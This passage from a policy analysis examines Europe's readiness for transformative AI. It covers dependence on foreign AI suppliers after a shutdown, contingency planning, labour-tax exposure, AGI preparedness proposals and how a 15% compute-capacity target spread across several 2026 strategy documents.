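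The think tank CEPS (2026) objects that a public agency has to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to European infrastructure. It wants the AI Office to be able to test AI models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on what developers report. The Office has the legal power to demand access, but using that power takes staff and secure computers, so the shortage of expertise would limit the Office even if every developer cooperated.

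### Crisis plans

The EU's emergency plans include the Preparedness Union Strategy and a crisis procedure for large cyberattacks. The cyberattack procedure would apply whether or not the attacker used AI. But the AI strategies contain no plan for suddenly losing a model that many organisations use.

A plan for losing access to AI models could be fairly simple. Officials would need to know which essential services depend on which models. Each service would need a substitute, perhaps an open-weight model on its own computers, and would have to practise switching to it. Someone would also have to decide who gets scarce computing power first if all the services switched on the same day. In June the Commission was still working out the practical consequences two days after the shutdown, which suggests that nobody had a ready list of affected users.

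Treating AI as a normal technology is a likely cause of Europe's lack of preparation for losing an important AI supplier, because cost and limited legal powers don't explain it well. A country doesn't need to believe in AGI to prepare for such a loss, as Europe learned when Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022. But AI strategies that measure success by adoption draw attention to how many firms use AI and away from what happens when it stops working. The July action plan may start to correct this for cybersecurity.

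### Taxes and welfare

European governments get about half of their tax revenue from labour, mainly through income tax and social security contributions. Those contributions often directly fund pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits. This system would work badly if AI took over a large share of paid work.

Dependence on foreign AI is a budget problem as well as a security one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company spends €1 million a year on wages, on which the state collects €400,000, and then replaces those workers with AI. If the company keeps the €1 million as profit and pays 25% tax on it, the state collects €250,000. If it instead pays €800,000 to an American AI supplier and keeps €200,000, the state collects only €50,000 from the profit. The state may also have to support the former workers, though some of the lost revenue would return if they found other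 jobs.

This tax system is much older than AI, but treating AI as a normal technology probably helps explain why governments have no public plan for changing it. If AI adds a fraction of a percentage point to growth and most people keep working, ageing is a more urgent reason for reform. The finance ministers' September note did raise the issue of taxes that favour machines over workers, and Gaveas reported tax and welfare proposals in the November blueprint. Agreeing on a reform would be difficult in any case, but a finance ministry could calculate on its own how much revenue it would lose if a tenth or a third of wages disappeared.

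### The call for an AGI preparedness report

Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that Europe was not ready for AGI, which they thought plausible by the 2030s. They reviewed about 300 sources, all in English, and assessed whether Europe's governments understand frontier AI, whether it has the resources and bargaining power to influence AI development, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded.

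Europe's strongest bargaining asset is ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips. Threatening to withhold those machines from America would be risky, because ASML relies on American technology and staff and Europe depends on the United States for its defence. Export licences are also mostly up to national governments. The EU's other asset is its market, with about 440 million consumers and 17% of the world's economic output. Yet the Biden administration planned limits on AI chip exports that would have applied to 18 EU countries. The next administration dropped the rule, but the plan had given Europe a warning about access well before June 2026.

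The third assessment was that the existing strategies were increasingly ambitious but too scattered. Several Commission departments and 27 governments are responsible for different parts, and they don't have to share assumptions about how fast AI will progress. This matches the division between the AI Office and the Commission's economists.

One proposal calls for an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Draghi's report on competitiveness, rather than a list of policies. A politically senior and technically credible author would lead a small team of experts and be free to reach uncomfortable conclusions. The team would work out how Europe can profit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions can adapt to rapid change, and how Europe can help keep the world stable. Some of the experts might have to be paid several times the normal EU salary.

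A report may be a slow way to address an urgent problem. By one count, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations after a year. Negele and colleagues reply that acting without a plan could be worse, since hundreds of billions of euros for data centres would be wasted if the technology changed direction. That is a good reason to study expensive measures before adopting them, but a weaker reason to delay cheap ones.

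The Commission does not appear to have ordered the report. If von der Leyen had done so when the proposal came out on 16 December 2025, the suggested six-month deadline would have fallen four days after the order to Anthropic. There is no way to know whether a finished report would have improved Europe's response.

The nearest equivalent is much narrower. In April 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, and in July it published the findings of more than 100 experts. They said the next one to two years could be decisive and that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones. They considered computing power and the energy to run it most urgent, and they wanted frontier AI to become a political priority. The findings are not the European Commission's official position, according to its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings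 on EU competitiveness* (2026).

The forum can't be counted as a response to Negele and colleagues, because it was meant to guide the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission had announced two months before they published. Its published findings are about building and obtaining frontier AI, and mostly don't cover what AGI would do to jobs, taxes and public institutions. Still, the forum shows that part of the Commission now hears a very different account of AI from the one in the Commission's adoption strategies.

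### Access before a European frontier model

In September 2026 a group of outside experts published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, the kind of plan they thought Europe lacked. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the 14-member senior council behind it. Members included Aghion, Bengio, the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar. Acemoglu, whose formula produces some of the lowest growth forecasts, also joined. He may not endorse every proposal, but his membership suggests that an economist can expect modest average growth and still think Europe should prepare for faster growth.

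The project accepted no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. A few people from the AI industry commented on drafts but had no vote or veto. The group warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals" (in translation), according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

Their plan has three pillars: secure access to frontier AI, economic strength, and safety, which includes protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. It also has detailed chapters on compute and robotics for the officials who would have to carry out the proposals.

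Access comes first because the contributors think that Europe can't thrive in a world with transformative AI if others can deny it the best systems. Europe could secure access by building its own frontier models or by obtaining guarantees for foreign ones. The contributors discuss both options but concentrate on guarantees because building frontier models would cost so much. Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports their estimate of roughly €800 billion over the first three years. That is about €267 billion a year, almost as much as the EU would spend annually under its entire proposed budget of nearly €2 trillion. Europe might still fail to catch up after spending that much.

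The priority is sensible if somebody can enforce the guarantee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the group wants willing member states to form an alliance and use Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, above all ASML. The events of June show how difficult enforcement could be. Delaying a new chip-making machine would do little to end a three-week shutdown, because the machine might not have produced any chips for months anyway. Refusing to service existing machines would hurt sooner but would also invite retaliation. A guarantee seems more likely to work if losing European data centres, customers or equipment would harm the United States every day.

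Even a good guarantee of access might not cover the most important models. A government could honour a promise to supply any model on general sale while keeping a system like Mythos for its own companies and security services. European negotiators would have to specify which models the guarantee covers, how soon after release Europe gets them, and who may use them. Europe would also need a substitute while a dispute is unresolved, so its own models retain some value as insurance even if they are a year behind.

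Besides adoption, the contributors deliberately left out many topics they acknowledge are urgent, including military AI, the environment, education, child safety, AI's effect on public information and the distribution of its gains. Leaving out adoption does little harm because official strategies already cover it. Leaving out the distribution of gains is more serious because official strategies barely cover it either. Even with guaranteed access to excellent AI, Europe could have trouble paying pensions if the profits went to a few companies and wages shrank.

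### How the 15% target travelled

Three documents published within six months of one another set nearly the same target for computing power:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Target | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June | *Europe 2031* | 15% of world AI capacity by 2031 | Avoid dependence and decline |
| 14 September | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | 15% by 2030 | Build strength for a world with transformative AI |
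| 30 November | Industrial AI blueprint | 15% by 2030 | Make European industry competitive |

The first two come from overlapping groups of people. Negele, like Juijn, helped write both the RAND Europe report and *Europe 2031* (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*). Michiel Bakker, who also co-wrote the RAND Europe report, sat on the senior council for the September strategy. It would be unsurprising if the number had passed from one to the other, though nobody has documented this.

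The link to Snabe's blueprint is weaker. He and the September group both presented their work to the AI Board on 18 November, so he could have known their target by then, but no published source shows where he got his own. The AI Office's experts had already recommended ambitious targets for 2030 in July, although the Office's summary gives no percentage. He and the group could also easily have chosen 15% separately, because it is three times Europe's present share and close to the EU's 17% share of the world economy.

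The blueprint therefore includes the measure but not the main argument others had made for it. Snabe has his own reason for the measure, because factories that use a lot of AI will need a lot of computing power. He didn't necessarily take the idea from the others and drop their argument. The Commission hasn't formally adopted the target.

All three versions are harder to achieve than "three times today's capacity" suggests, because the rest of the world is building too:

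growth Europe needs = 3 × growth of world capacity

If world AI capacity triples by 2030, Europe needs nine times what it has now. The Commission earlier aimed to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If Europe's AI capacity tripled along with it and the world total also tripled, Europe's share would still be about 5%.

The reason for the 15% target would matter once Europe started building. A planner interested in industry would want cheap computing power close to customers, and would build less if demand turned out to be low. A planner worried about losing access would pay for spare capacity, keep some of it under European control and reserve it for hospitals, power grids and defence in an emergency. American companies could supply most of the 15% and completely satisfy the first planner, but the second would still have to consider who could switch off that computing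 power.
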